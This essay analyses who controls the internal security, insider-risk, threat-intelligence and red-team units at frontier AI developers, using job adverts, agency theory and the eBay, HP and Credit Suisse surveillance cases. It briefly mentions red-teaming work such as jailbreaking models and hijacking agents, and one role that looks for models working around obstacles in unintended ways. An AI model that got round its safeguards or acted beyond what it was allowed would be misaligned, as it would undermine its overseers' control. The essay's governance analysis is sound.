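# Independence of internal security and red-team units at frontier AI developers

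## What these units do and whom they answer to

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies employ people to guard their secrets and look for weaknesses in what they build. Some of these people can see what colleagues do on company computers. Others track hostile hackers or attack the company's own models and networks. The independence of these units depends on who gives them orders and who can get rid of them when their findings are unwelcome.

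A board of directors or a government regulator has few ways of its own to learn that a model is dangerous or that an insider has stolen it. Security investigators and testers are the first to learn much of what either could know, and their findings then pass up through people who may have reasons to withhold them.

Developers' job advertisements describe this work in some detail, listing duties and the temperament the employer hopes for. They do not specify whose approval an investigator needs before opening a colleague's files, though rules about that may well exist.

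### Four kinds of unit

Internal security protects a company's premises, systems, secrets and people. The insider-risk team, which is part of internal security, looks for theft, leaks or sabotage by people with authorised access, so it investigates colleagues. The duties in Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* advertisement include interviewing employees and analysing logs from three kinds of monitoring software: one pools security records from across the network, one detects confidential data leaving the company, and one flags users who behave unusually.

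OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* role covers unreleased products and confidential hardware, and draws on a wider range of records: visitor logs, device logs, data from collaboration tools, shipping papers and communications metadata (who contacted whom and when, not what they wrote). Whoever takes the job also develops the playbooks, evidence-handling standards and escalation paths for these investigations. The investigator therefore drafts the rules for using their own powers, which is not unusual in a new team.

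Investigations can extend beyond the company's own systems. OpenAI advertised for an *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator*, a vacancy it has since closed. The job included monitoring social media and public records, running due-diligence checks on individuals and working with law enforcement. OpenAI's security staff also have a tool that searches employees' Slack messages and email for the source of a leak, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*.

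None of these advertisements mentions a power to punish. The holder of OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator* post writes reports and briefings for "senior management and other stakeholders". Engineers hired under OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* description supply evidence to the legal and human-resources departments, which can act on it. These engineers also write and tune the detection rules, which influence whose names investigators see first. A rule might, for example, treat heavy downloading as suspicious.

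Threat-intelligence teams collect and analyse information on outside actors who attack the company or misuse its models. In OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* role, investigators directly query and combine internal telemetry (automatic records of how people use the company's systems), public sources, vendor data and the output of in-house safety tools. Their findings inform enforcement against abusers and briefings for the company's leadership. Anthropic's *Technical Scaled Abuse Threat Investigator* investigates fraud, scams and model distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Most of the people in the records these teams examine are customers, who can include journalists, officials and the developer's own critics.

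Abuse investigators do similar work, and sometimes they investigate a model's own behavior. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)* looks for cases in which a model acts with unexpected independence, such as by persisting at a task or working around an obstacle in a way nobody intended. The investigator proposes better safeguards and explains the findings to technical, policy and leadership staff.

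A red team is a group of people assigned to attack a system, model or plan in order to find its weaknesses. When the target is a model, the testers want to know what help it could give an attacker and whether its safeguards hold. The job in OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* advertisement is to answer both questions about hacking. The specialist tries to jailbreak the model (trick it into dropping its safeguards), checks whether an outsider could hijack an AI agent, and writes recommendations for other departments. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* turns tests of biological misuse into "concise risk calls and recommended next steps", and does the last biological review before the company pays awards to outside researchers who report problems. That review gives the specialist real authority, but only over the awards. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* stages attacks to show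 how a model might pursue harmful goals, and the researcher's insights will "directly influence" product launches, which is well short of a power to veto them.

Anthropic has more than one red team. Its job description for *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* sought an engineer to build autonomous adversarial systems and defences against them. It placed the team in the company's Policy organisation and said the work would inform decisions "at the highest levels of the company". In March 2026 Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team into a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder who took the title Head of Public Benefit. A separate role, *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), belongs to the trust-and-safety department and involves attacking Anthropic's products as a criminal would, including through payment fraud.

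Other red teams attack the company's own systems, with its permission. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Offensive Security* simulates advanced attackers across the company's cloud services and machines, then presents the results to engineers and executives. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* breaks into products such as Codex, a coding agent, and writes up each flaw with the steps to reproduce it, its likely impact and advice on repair. The tester works with engineering teams on the fix, then checks it. OpenAI wants to automate much of this work. Its *Offensive Security Agent Engineer* will build AI agents that probe the company's infrastructure continuously, with human staff approving or rejecting dangerous actions. Such a team ends up with a list of working ways into the company's systems, including flaws that haven't been fixed yet.

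### From staff to shareholders

All these employees are near the bottom of a management chain, which can have many levels. They report to managers, who answer to the executives, meaning the chief executive and the senior managers who run the company day to day. Anthropic's *Head of Security Risk*, for example, reports to a Head of Security Risk & Compliance. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) named a chief information security officer, Vitaly Gudanets, and described a chief technology officer who reports to the president, Daniela Amodei. A worrying result can come to sound a little less serious each time someone passes it up the chain.

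The board of directors supervises the executives. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. It does not run the company, and it learns most of what it knows from the executives. Shareholders usually elect the directors but do not give orders to staff. Regulators are outside the company's chain of command. They can demand documents or impose penalties where the law gives them that power; otherwise, they can only request cooperation.

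Anthropic also has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, under the structure in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, the trust controls a majority of the board seats, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The trust can elect and remove the directors in those seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, so it would have to act through those directors.

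### Five powers in a reporting line

An organisation chart draws one line from a unit to its superior. That line bundles together five powers, and different people can hold them.

Whoever has the power to direct the unit chooses what it investigates or attacks. A red team that isn't allowed to test a product can't find its flaws. The power to receive findings determines who sees a result first, and whether they see the original or a summary. For instance, OpenAI's biosafety specialist briefs leadership "when needed", so someone has to decide when a briefing is needed.

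Funding covers salaries, tools and, for a model red team, computing time. An executive can deprive a unit of these by cutting its budget, without giving it an improper order. The power to appoint or dismiss the unit's head works more through what the head expects to happen. A head of security who knows that one executive can fire them or hold back a promotion may know which findings would be unwelcome without being told.

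The last power is the power to publish findings outside the company. OpenAI's misalignment researchers write "internal or external papers", and it matters a good deal who chooses between the two. Anthropic has promised that its Institute will report "candidly" on what the company learns, but Anthropic also employs the Institute's staff. More publication is not always better. Outsiders have a strong interest in a red team's results on a dangerous model, but very little claim to an insider-risk file on a named employee who turned out to be innocent.

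We can learn a fair amount from the advertisements about who receives a unit's findings, but very little about who can dismiss its head. This matters because a reform can change who receives the findings without changing who controls the unit. If a red team sends its reports to the board but depends on the chief executive for its budget and jobs, it may still write with the chief executive in mind.

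### Capture and self-direction

A unit is captured when it serves the private interest of the people it should check, or of the executive who commands it. For example, a chief executive might hear that two researchers have been talking to a director about a rushed launch, and ask the insider-risk team to open a leak inquiry. The team then pulls the researchers' message records and reports whom they have been meeting. The purpose of these searches is improper, but each one looks like the team's normal work because the logs do not record why it was made.

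Self-direction means that a unit pursues aims or uses methods that none of its overseers has authorised. For example, a unit's investigators might become convinced that a foreign intelligence service has a source among the research staff. They start a file on every employee with relatives in that country and hire a contractor to follow two of them home. No executive asked for this and no director knows. This is self-direction even if the investigators are sincere and right about the spy.

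| Unit | What it may read, collect or attack | Usual superior | Harm under capture | Harm under self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal security, with its insider-risk team | Device logs, access records and communications metadata of staff; interviews with employees | Head of security | An executive finds out who is talking to the board, or shields an ally from investigation | Investigators keep files on staff without grounds for suspicion |
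| Threat intelligence and abuse investigation | Records of how customers use the models; public sources; vendors' data | Head of security or of investigations | An executive looks up a critic's account, or protects a large customer who misuses the models | Analysts hack a suspect's computers, or hand customers' data to a government on their own initiative |
| Red team for models | The company's models and their safeguards | Head of safety, investigations or public benefit | A dangerous ability goes unreported before a launch | Testers build or share dangerous material beyond the agreed test |
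| Red team for the company's own systems | Networks, cloud services, staff computers and products | Head of security | Executives hide a serious flaw from the board or from customers | Testers keep a secret way into the systems |

Developers seem to look for self-starters. OpenAI wants its investigator of hardware secrets to work "with minimal supervision" and its threat investigators to be comfortable "with minimal oversight". Anthropic wants insider-risk investigators who can work "with minimal oversight while managing sensitive cases" and who notice gaps and "fill them without being asked". This is stock recruiting language and doesn't prove what approvals the companies require, but a readiness to work with little oversight is an odd trait to select for in people who examine their colleagues' records.

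### Independent of executives, answerable to whom

Executives can bury a finding or misuse an investigation, which is a reason to remove these units from their control. Someone must still decide what the insider-risk team investigates, though, and if no rule names that person, the head of the unit decides by default. A measure meant to prevent capture by executives then lets the unit direct itself.

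The board is the obvious new superior for these units because it already stands above the chief executive, but it is better placed to exercise some of the five powers than others. Directors who meet a few times a year can receive a report or stop an executive from dismissing the head of a red team, but they can hardly run a threat-intelligence team during an attack, and there is a good case for leaving daily direction with on-site managers.

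A company's board is not always fully separate from its executives. Daniela Amodei is both Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes. KSL adds that the company is using an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to seat Amodei on the board's nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent. A unit that answered to the board through its chair would therefore answer to an executive, so a rule requiring units to answer to the board would have to specify which directors.

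A red team could report higher still, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, according to NDTV Profit, and the trust does not manage daily operations. A chief executive would have trouble pressuring such trustees, but they would struggle to tell whether a red team that briefed them twice a year was leaving out anything important.

Whether some acts count as misconduct depends on who oversees the unit. Suppose the head of a red team sends a report on a dangerous model straight to the independent directors, over the chief executive's objection. The head has done the job properly if the company's rules entitle those directors to the report. But if no overseer has authorised that route, sending the report is self-direction, even if the motive is good and the report is accurate.

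## How a security or intelligence unit slips out of control

A board can hold all five powers over a security unit and still have little say in what the unit does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects. The superior has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she likes best and can ignore the subordinate's advice. If she doesn't, she approves whatever he proposes, because a project she chose without information might be much worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1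 − E) × e.

Suppose directors understand one in ten of the matters their security team could investigate, while the head of security understands nine in ten. The head then makes the effective choice 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) without any formal right to make it. This may be harmless. Aghion and Tirole define congruence as the share, from 0 to 1, of her best possible payoff that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. When congruence is close to 1, the superior loses very little by approving proposals unread.

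A superior can regain real authority by learning more, but her subordinate will investigate less if he expects her to overrule him, since he investigates partly in the hope of getting his own way. He may also tell her less if their aims differ widely, because he fears what she will do with the information. Real authority shifts to him when she has too much to oversee, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. A part-time board could face all three conditions at once during a cyberattack.

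### Paying for silence

Capture requires at least three parties: one who checks, one who is checked and one who relies on the check. Jean Tirole modelled this arrangement in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker, whose output depends on effort and on how easy the job is. The owner can't see how easy the job is. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of this and sometimes learns nothing, and can hide proof but can't forge it.

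When the job is easy, the worker can meet a modest target with little effort and wants the owner to keep believing the job is hard. The worker therefore offers the supervisor a share of the benefit for reporting that there was nothing to find. The owner can't tell when this has happened, because honest supervisors sometimes find nothing too. The owner can respond by rewarding the supervisor for unwelcome evidence by at least as much as the worker would pay to suppress it, which costs more when the worker has more to lose.

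At an AI developer, the board corresponds to the owner, the red team to the supervisor, and the executive who wants to launch a model to the worker. If the red team finds a dangerous ability but reports no serious problems, the board can't distinguish its report from that of a team that tested honestly and found none. The executive already decides the team's salaries, promotions and computing time, and so can reward its silence through the ordinary budget, without a bribe. To get an honest report, the board would have to offer the team more than the executive does, and the executive is spending the company's own money.

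Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added a deal made before any evidence exists, in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking. They showed that the owner can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to turn up information cheaply. Thorough tests of a frontier model take a lot of skilled labour and computing time, so this result may not apply to them. If an executive prevents a test from happening, there is also no suppressed report for anyone to discover.

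### Inspections, complaints and punishment

An owner who can't rely on the supervisor needs another way to check. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for trouble themselves, for example by reading documents, holding hearings and commissioning scientific studies (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had good reason to prefer fire alarms, which take less of its time and effort and draw its attention to violations that people care about.

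The argument for relying on affected people to raise an alarm, rather than on patrols, is weaker for units that work in secret. Unlike a farmer who is refused a subsidy, an employee doesn't know when an investigator has read their messages. Often the only people who could raise an alarm are the investigator's own colleagues. Anyone overseeing an insider-risk or threat-intelligence team therefore has to rely much more on patrols, such as unannounced checks of who searched for what.

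Catching misconduct doesn't stop it unless the culprit faces consequences. The political scientist Peter Feaver included this point in *Armed Servants* (2003), his account of how civilians control the US military. He describes soldiers as "working" when they diligently do what civilians want and "shirking" when they don't. According to *Agency Theory*, an article that assesses the book, even officers who energetically pursue a policy are shirking if their civilian superiors reject it. Acting on their own judgment counts as shirking even when it makes the country safer because, Feaver argues, in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong".

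That right does not transfer neatly to a chief executive, because civilian leaders get it from voters, while an executive's authority comes from the board. A red team that obeys an executive's order to hide a result from the directors is working for the executive but shirking its duty to the board.

Feaver lists six ways for civilians to monitor the military. The mildest include selecting officers carefully and offering them looser supervision in return for good conduct. Others include alarms and patrols, and the harshest is taking a task away from the military. He also lists punishments, from budget cuts and forced retirement to court martial. Earlier models mostly assumed that punishment follows automatically once an overseer detects shirking. Feaver dropped that assumption. In his model, officers consider whether civilians will catch them, and then whether civilians will punish them.

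Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, summarises how Feaver applied this to American history. President Harry Truman, though unpopular, dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, a popular war hero, and this taught officers to expect punishment. They generally obeyed during the Cold War despite many disagreements with civilians. In the 1990s civilians monitored the military closely, but officers shirked anyway because the disagreements had grown and they doubted that President Bill Clinton, whose relations with the military were uneasy, would punish them. The popularity of Colin Powell, their most senior general, weakened Clinton's position further. Two periods in one country can't settle much, but they suggest that close monitoring is of limited use to an overseer who looks unable to act on it. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, re-examined the cases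 of MacArthur and Powell to work out when civilians do punish.

Much of this fits into one condition, which economists also use for ordinary crime. A unit breaks the rules when

b > p × F

where b is what its members gain by breaking them, p is the probability that an overseer detects it, and F is the penalty. After Feaver, F has to mean the penalty that the unit really expects, which may be a good deal smaller than the one in the staff handbook.

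### Five routes out of control

**The unit knows more than its overseer.** This gap exists from the start, because overseers hire experts for knowledge they lack themselves. The head of the unit proposes what to investigate and how, and overseers who can't judge the proposal approve it. The results are just as hard for them to judge, since the unit usually writes the account of its own work. A director could have a complete log of an investigator's searches and still not see which were improper. Here p is low even though nobody has hidden anything. This route leads mainly to self-direction.

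Writing ten years after the September 11 attacks, Amy Zegart found the same weakness in Congress's oversight of US intelligence agencies. Officials had withheld information, but Congress also had limited expertise and little power over the agencies' budgets, and Zegart traced both failings partly to electoral incentives. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a split between scholars who think expert officials will systematically mislead legislators and those who trust oversight to deal with the problem. How well oversight works probably depends on how much effort overseers put into learning the subject, and Zegart thought Congress had little reason to make that effort.

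**Secrecy limits oversight.** Telling very few people about a leak inquiry makes sense, because the suspect may be innocent and a guilty one may delete the evidence. But nobody else can then question the inquiry, and those who know about it often can't consult anyone about what they have seen. If the head of the unit decides who needs to know, the head also decides who can oversee the unit.

Secrecy can also weaken the overseers' own efforts. In *Secrecy and negligence*, Bendix and Quirk studied how the US National Security Agency (NSA) came to collect Americans' communication records on a huge scale. They blamed Congress's neglect of the subject for much of what the executive branch did alone. Their full paper for Brookings, which draws on hearings, debates and declassified documents, also faults the Bush and Obama administrations for ignoring limits in the law. According to a Brennan Center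 conference report, Congress and the courts similarly ceded power to presidents because legislators and judges trusted the country's leaders out of habit and knew little about how secret work was done.

Secrecy leads to both capture and self-direction, because the same locked file can hide an executive's private errand or an investigator's obsession.

**Superiors give vague orders that they can later deny.** An executive tells the head of security to find out who is talking to reporters and adds that there is no need to go into detail. The head of security passes the order on, a little more urgently, to an investigator, who is given no limits and obtains a journalist's phone records. If the leak stops, the executive gets what they wanted. If the police find out, the executive can truthfully deny having asked for phone records, and the investigator can point out that nobody prohibited obtaining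 them.

Like much ordinary delegation, the executive's vague order sets a goal and leaves the method to staff. It is dangerous because the executive does not want to know which method they choose, so nobody corrects the investigator's guess about what is acceptable. These guesses reflect the investigator's own habits. In *Principled Agents* (2017), a study of the US armed services, each service interprets ambiguous policy through its own culture. Former police officers, spies and software engineers would presumably read the same vague instruction differently.

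When orders are vague, a unit may correctly guess that the executive wants a private favour and carry it out, which is capture, or it may use the latitude to pursue its own aims, which is self-direction. Vague orders also give everyone involved less reason to fear punishment, because the executive can deny ordering what was done and the staff may expect protection from a superior who would rather not have the matter discussed.

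**The unit holds damaging information about its overseers.** J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the US Federal Bureau of Investigation for decades until 1972, kept files on the private lives of politicians. A company's investigators can collect similar information without seeking it. For example, they might read a suspected leaker's messages and find conversations with a director. Even without an explicit threat, the director then has a personal reason to stay on good terms with the head of security if they know or suspect what is in the file.

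The information may also concern the overseers' own failures. A director who once approved an improper search, or failed to ask about it, will look bad if the next one is exposed, so each lapse makes the next harder to punish. Here p can be high and still deter nobody, because the overseers who detect the misconduct are afraid to act. The result is usually self-direction. If an executive obtains the information and uses it to keep the board quiet, the unit is also captured.

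**One executive becomes the unit's sole patron.** This usually begins innocently, when an executive takes an interest in the unit, finds it money and answers its calls at night. In time the unit's head reports only to that executive, and other managers stop expecting reports. The unit's budget, and perhaps its survival, then depends on that executive's career, so its staff have a reason to protect the executive from scrutiny and do them favours.

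STELLAR WIND, a secret American surveillance programme, came close to slipping out of control. According to The Intercept (2015), former NSA inspector general Joel Brenner said that the Vice President's office ran it directly and put it under the personal control of the Vice President's counsel, David Addington. Brenner concluded that the programme plainly violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. He recalled asking colleagues why the White House didn't simply have Congress change the law, but said the question was academic because Addington was driving the policy and detested the statute.

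Having a sole patron leads to capture, because the patron can change every term in the condition. The patron can raise b with promotions and bonuses, lower p by controlling who sees the unit's reports, and lower F by promising protection. Self-direction is less likely while the patron pays attention, since someone is giving the unit orders. Real failures, including those at eBay, Hewlett-Packard, Credit Suisse and the CIA, usually involve more than one route.

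### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a unit's members would gain b = 10 by breaking the rules and the penalty if caught is F = 50. To deter them, overseers need a detection probability above 0.2, because at 0.2 the expected penalty (0.2 × 50 = 10) only equals the gain.

A single channel, such as a yearly audit, detects the misconduct with probability 0.15. The expected penalty is then 7.5, which is too low to deter the unit, so it goes ahead. If there is a second channel of the same quality, such as a line to an independent director, and the two work independently, the unit escapes only if both miss the misconduct. That happens with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The probability of detection rises to 0.2775 and the expected penalty to 13.9, which is enough to deter the unit.

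| Arrangement | Detection probability p | Expected penalty p × F | Does it deter a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.15 | 7.5 | No |
| Two independent channels | 0.2775 | 13.9 | Yes |
| Two channels that rely on the same summary | 0.15 | 7.5 | No |
| Two channels, and one executive can block both half the time | 0.139 | 6.9 | No |
| Two channels, and the executive can block only one of them, half the time | 0.214 | 10.7 | Yes, just |

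If an executive can block both channels half the time, the company is slightly worse protected than it would be with a single channel that nobody can block. With these numbers, deterrence fails once the executive can stop both reports more than about 28% of the time, but it holds if the executive can interfere with only one channel. This is the reasoning behind dual reporting, in which a unit answers to management for its daily work and to the board or an outside body for its findings.

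The expected penalty is also 6.9 if both channels stay open but overseers punish only half of the misconduct they detect (0.2775 × 0.5 × 50). A company could try to compensate by raising the penalty, F, which would have to exceed about 67 with one channel. But a company can't do much more to people than dismiss them and sue them.

More detection also has a drawback that the condition omits. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, describes a choice between internal monitors, who tend to be biased against the public, and external ones, who make staff worry too much about being investigated. Staff who fear every inquiry may avoid legitimate work that could go wrong, and an insider-risk team in that state would not pursue real thieves.

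Staff may also respond to better monitoring in ways that a fixed gain and penalty can't represent. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) argued that commanders who see new technology eroding their autonomy bargain tacitly with the president over how many resources to commit to a crisis. A head of security could bargain similarly, for instance by exaggerating a threat to get a larger team.

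### Loyalty, norms and honest disagreement

Most people don't calculate b and p before deciding whether to open a colleague's email. Many would never open one without cause, even if detection were impossible, because they think it wrong or because their profession forbids it. Feaver accounted for this by counting honour among the things officers want, which in effect lowers their gain from shirking. This preserves the condition but makes it hard to test, because any surprising act of obedience can be attributed to honour.

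Loyalty is harder to classify because its effect depends on whom people are loyal to. Investigators loyal to the company may refuse an executive's improper request, while those loyal to the head of the unit may carry it out and keep quiet afterwards, which lowers p. Employers can influence this through hiring, but the traits they want may conflict. Feaver thought it at least plausible that the personality of a good battlefield officer also makes for a difficult subordinate. An employer that wants investigators who need little supervision takes a similar risk.

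The condition is least useful when people honestly disagree about what the rules allow. In October 2001 John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote a memo arguing that the president's role as commander-in-chief gave him the authority to carry out STELLAR WIND alone. Critics in POGO's *Secrets, Surveillance, and Scandals* reply that the memo lacked basic legal reasoning and that FISA had already set the limits. An analyst who relied on the memo could still believe that the program broke no rule and so expect no penalty, in which case a larger F would not deter them.

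A court's approval may not settle whether a unit is acting within its authority. A judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secret Surveillance and the Crisis of Legitimacy* recounts that Marc Rotenberg and colleagues at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued that the court had no legal power to authorise such a programme. In their view, the NSA was collecting the records without valid authority despite the judge's order.

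## Four cases of security units used or acting outside their authority

The argument over the NSA's telephone records was about what the law allowed. In the four cases below, the harder question was often who had wanted the actions taken. Security staff at eBay stalked a married couple who wrote about the company. Detectives working for Hewlett-Packard posed as other people to get their phone records. Credit Suisse had its own executives followed, and CIA employees searched files belonging to the Senate committee investigating the agency.

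### eBay, 2019

Ina and David Steiner publish EcommerceBytes, a newsletter about online selling, and live in Natick, Massachusetts. By the spring of 2019 its coverage had angered eBay's chief executive, Devin Wenig, as well as Steve Wymer, who ran communications, and Wendy Jones, who ran global operations. Jim Baugh, the head of security, reported to Jones, who reported to Wenig.

eBay admitted the main facts in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, signed in January 2024. The federal judge in the Steiners' civil suit, Saris (2025), in *Memorandum and Order*, set out further evidence. She had to read it in the Steiners' favour, because the question at that stage was only whether a jury could believe it. Some of it comes from Baugh, who had by then pleaded guilty to witness tampering.

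Nobody seems to have given Baugh an explicit order. He testified that in May 2019 his superior, Jones, asked him to deal with the problem "off the radar" and said she didn't want to know the details. A week later Jones texted Wymer that she had told Baugh to stand down, but that Wymer could tell Baugh if he wanted him to proceed. Wymer replied with a thumbs up. On August 1 Wenig texted Wymer that if they were ever going to take Ina Steiner down, now was the time. Wymer passed this on to Baugh, wrote that he wanted her "DONE" and promised to manage any bad fallout. The pressure therefore came from an executive outside Baugh's reporting line, after Jones had left the decision to that executive.

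The executives had lawful options. In June a public relations consultant had suggested that eBay promote friendlier articles to push the newsletter down in search results, or close the Steiners' accounts for breaking the terms of use, but eBay did neither.

Starting on August 5, Baugh and six others sent the Steiners threatening messages, live cockroaches, a funeral wreath and a book about surviving the death of a spouse. They also advertised sexual encounters at the couple's address. Baugh and two colleagues flew to Boston to put a tracking device on the Steiners' car. The car was in a locked garage, so they followed David Steiner around town instead.

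The team kept its real plans on WhatsApp and prepaid phones and billed costs to an outside contractor. To give the team something to show the police, Baugh had an analyst write a false report naming the Steiners as eBay's top security threats, with instructions to say they had threatened staff ("make it up"). According to Saris, Baugh also hid the campaign from the contractor, which formally employed one of the analysts. None of Baugh's subordinates had complained about him through eBay's internal channels, which the Steiners' lawyers attributed to fear.

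The Steiners noticed the surveillance and went to the police, who traced a rental car to the team's hotel and asked eBay for help. That request reached a different group of eBay investigators, who passed it to the legal department. Baugh asked Wymer for "top cover" and lied to the investigators, but the company put him on leave eight days after its inquiry began and dismissed him in September. eBay therefore had people who could investigate its own security department, and they did so quickly once the police request gave them a reason to.

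All seven members of the team pleaded guilty. Baugh was sentenced to 57 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. eBay, Inc*. Three others received between one and two years, two analysts received home confinement, and a retired police captain received time served.

Prosecutors didn't charge the three executives. eBay dismissed Wymer for cause and let Jones retire with full benefits. The board asked Wenig to resign, partly because of the crimes, but the company praised him in public and gave no hint of this. Prosecutors said eBay paid him more than $40 million in severance, while the Steiners alleged $57 million.

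eBay itself paid a $3 million penalty, the legal maximum for the six felonies charged, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if it kept to the agreement for three years. It also had to accept an outside compliance monitor for three years, chosen by prosecutors from three candidates eBay proposed. To stop the monitor from seeking later work from eBay, the agreement bars the company from hiring the monitor's firm, or discussing doing so, until two years after the job ends. eBay described the monitor as still in place in *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its annual report filed in February 2026, and the agreement was due to run until at least January 2027.

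eBay also appointed a chief ethics officer who reports both to the general counsel and to the chair of the board's audit committee. It had to write rules for the security department, for its list of "persons of interest", and for the use of contractors and disappearing messages.

The Steiners' civil suit ended in July 2026, before trial. Willingham (2026), in *eBay will pay nearly $50 million after employees reportedly sent a Massachusetts*, reported that the Steiners would receive $48.7 million. eBay is paying $46.15 million, Wenig $2 million, Jones $500,000 and Wymer, whose messages were the most aggressive, $50,000. Another $7 million goes to charities, $1 million of it from Wenig. In its statement, eBay (2026) acknowledged the executives' "unprofessional tone", which understates messages that included a request for "ashes".

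No jury decided what the executives had meant. Baugh testified that without their input he wouldn't have given the Steiners "a second look", which suggests capture. But in April or May he had already told his analysts that they would write Ina Steiner an anonymous threatening letter, which they never sent. He also misled Wymer by telling him that an anonymous critic of eBay was David Steiner or someone close to the couple. Most likely, the executives set the aim and the unit chose the methods. It is much less clear whether the executives expected those methods to be criminal, and Saris thought a jury could infer that Jones had deliberately kept herself ignorant.

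### Hewlett-Packard, 2006

At Hewlett-Packard (HP), the order came from Patricia Dunn, the non-executive chair of the board, who wanted to know which director was talking to reporters. A first inquiry in 2005 had failed. HP started a second after the news site CNET published an article in January 2006 about a private strategy meeting.

Kevin Hunsaker, a senior HP lawyer and the company's director of ethics, led the investigation. He worked with a security manager, Anthony Gentilucci, and an outside detective, Ronald DeLia, who passed some of the work to other firms. Their investigators used "pretexting", contacting phone companies while posing as the customers whose call records they wanted. The targets included HP directors and nine journalists. The investigators also followed people, and posed as a fictitious HP insider to send a CNET reporter an email containing a hidden tracer.

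Unlike Baugh's team, these investigators discussed their methods in company email, which a House subcommittee published in September 2006. Hunsaker had asked how the detectives got the phone records. Gentilucci answered that they called operators under some ruse, and that he thought this was on the edge but acceptable. Hunsaker replied that he shouldn't have asked. An HP investigator, Vincent Nye, warned his superiors that the practice was unethical and probably illegal, but the inquiry continued.

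Most directors did not know how the inquiry worked, though some were its targets. The chief executive, Mark Hurd, received a report of the findings and later told Congress he had not read it.

In May 2006 Dunn told the board that the source was George Keyworth, a long-serving director. Another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest at the inquiry, and HP didn't tell investors why. Perkins kept pursuing the matter, and he went to the authorities after his phone company confirmed that someone had impersonated him to get his records. HP disclosed the pretexting that September. Its discovery depended on one of the people under investigation being a wealthy director with lawyers.

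Dunn, Hunsaker, Gentilucci and the general counsel, Ann Baskins, left the company. California charged Dunn, Hunsaker and three outside investigators with felonies. A judge dismissed the case against Dunn in 2007, and Hunsaker and two of the investigators avoided convictions in the state case by doing community service. The remaining investigator, Bryan Wagner, pleaded guilty to federal charges. Joseph and Matthew DePante of Action Research Group, the firm that did the pretexting, also pleaded guilty to federal charges, and each received probation in 2012. HP paid $14.5 million to settle California's civil case.

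Under that settlement, HP's chief ethics officer gained oversight of the company's investigations and a reporting line to the board's audit committee. HP also made Hurd chair as well as chief executive, so there was one fewer person at the top who could object to decisions.

Dunn had a legitimate reason to look for the leaker, because directors owe the company confidentiality, and there is no good evidence that she was pursuing a private interest. She testified that lawyers and security staff had assured her the methods were legal. The courts never settled whether she knew about the impersonation. If she didn't, the detectives used a method that their overseer hadn't authorised, which is self-direction. If she did, she was using the unit against directors who were supposed to supervise both it and her. In either case, the unit's reporting line to the board didn't protect the other directors,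 because the unit reported to the person who had ordered the inquiry.

### Credit Suisse, 2016 to 2019

Credit Suisse, then one of Switzerland's two biggest banks, had policies that neither prohibited nor regulated "observations", meaning physical surveillance of people. *Credit Suisse observation activities* (2021), a summary of findings by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, covers seven observations that the bank planned between 2016 and 2019, most of which it carried out.

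In two cases the bank watched members of its executive board in Switzerland, and in others it watched former employees and third parties abroad. According to Swissinfo, the bank acknowledged watching Peter Goerke, its former head of human resources, and Iqbal Khan, its former head of wealth management, who had moved to its rival UBS.

The security service was heavily involved in the operations, but FINMA did not trace them to one person. Different groups, which included some executive board members, knew about or decided on different observations. Several executive board members, for instance, heard in advance about a plan to watch an employee in Asia in August 2019. Most of the decisions were informal, with no comprehensible reasons given, and nobody documented the risks.

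Some of those involved also took care to leave few traces. They used outside text-messaging services, against the bank's policies, and hired the watchers through intermediaries. The bank paid very rudimentary invoices for the work, and someone later altered one to hide the cost of an observation.

The affair became public because Khan noticed people following him in Zurich in September 2019 and confronted them. A law firm hired by the bank attributed the operation to the chief operating officer, Pierre-Olivier Bouée, and found no evidence that the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam, had known about it. Bouée resigned. The surveillance of Goerke then became public, and Thiam left in early 2020.

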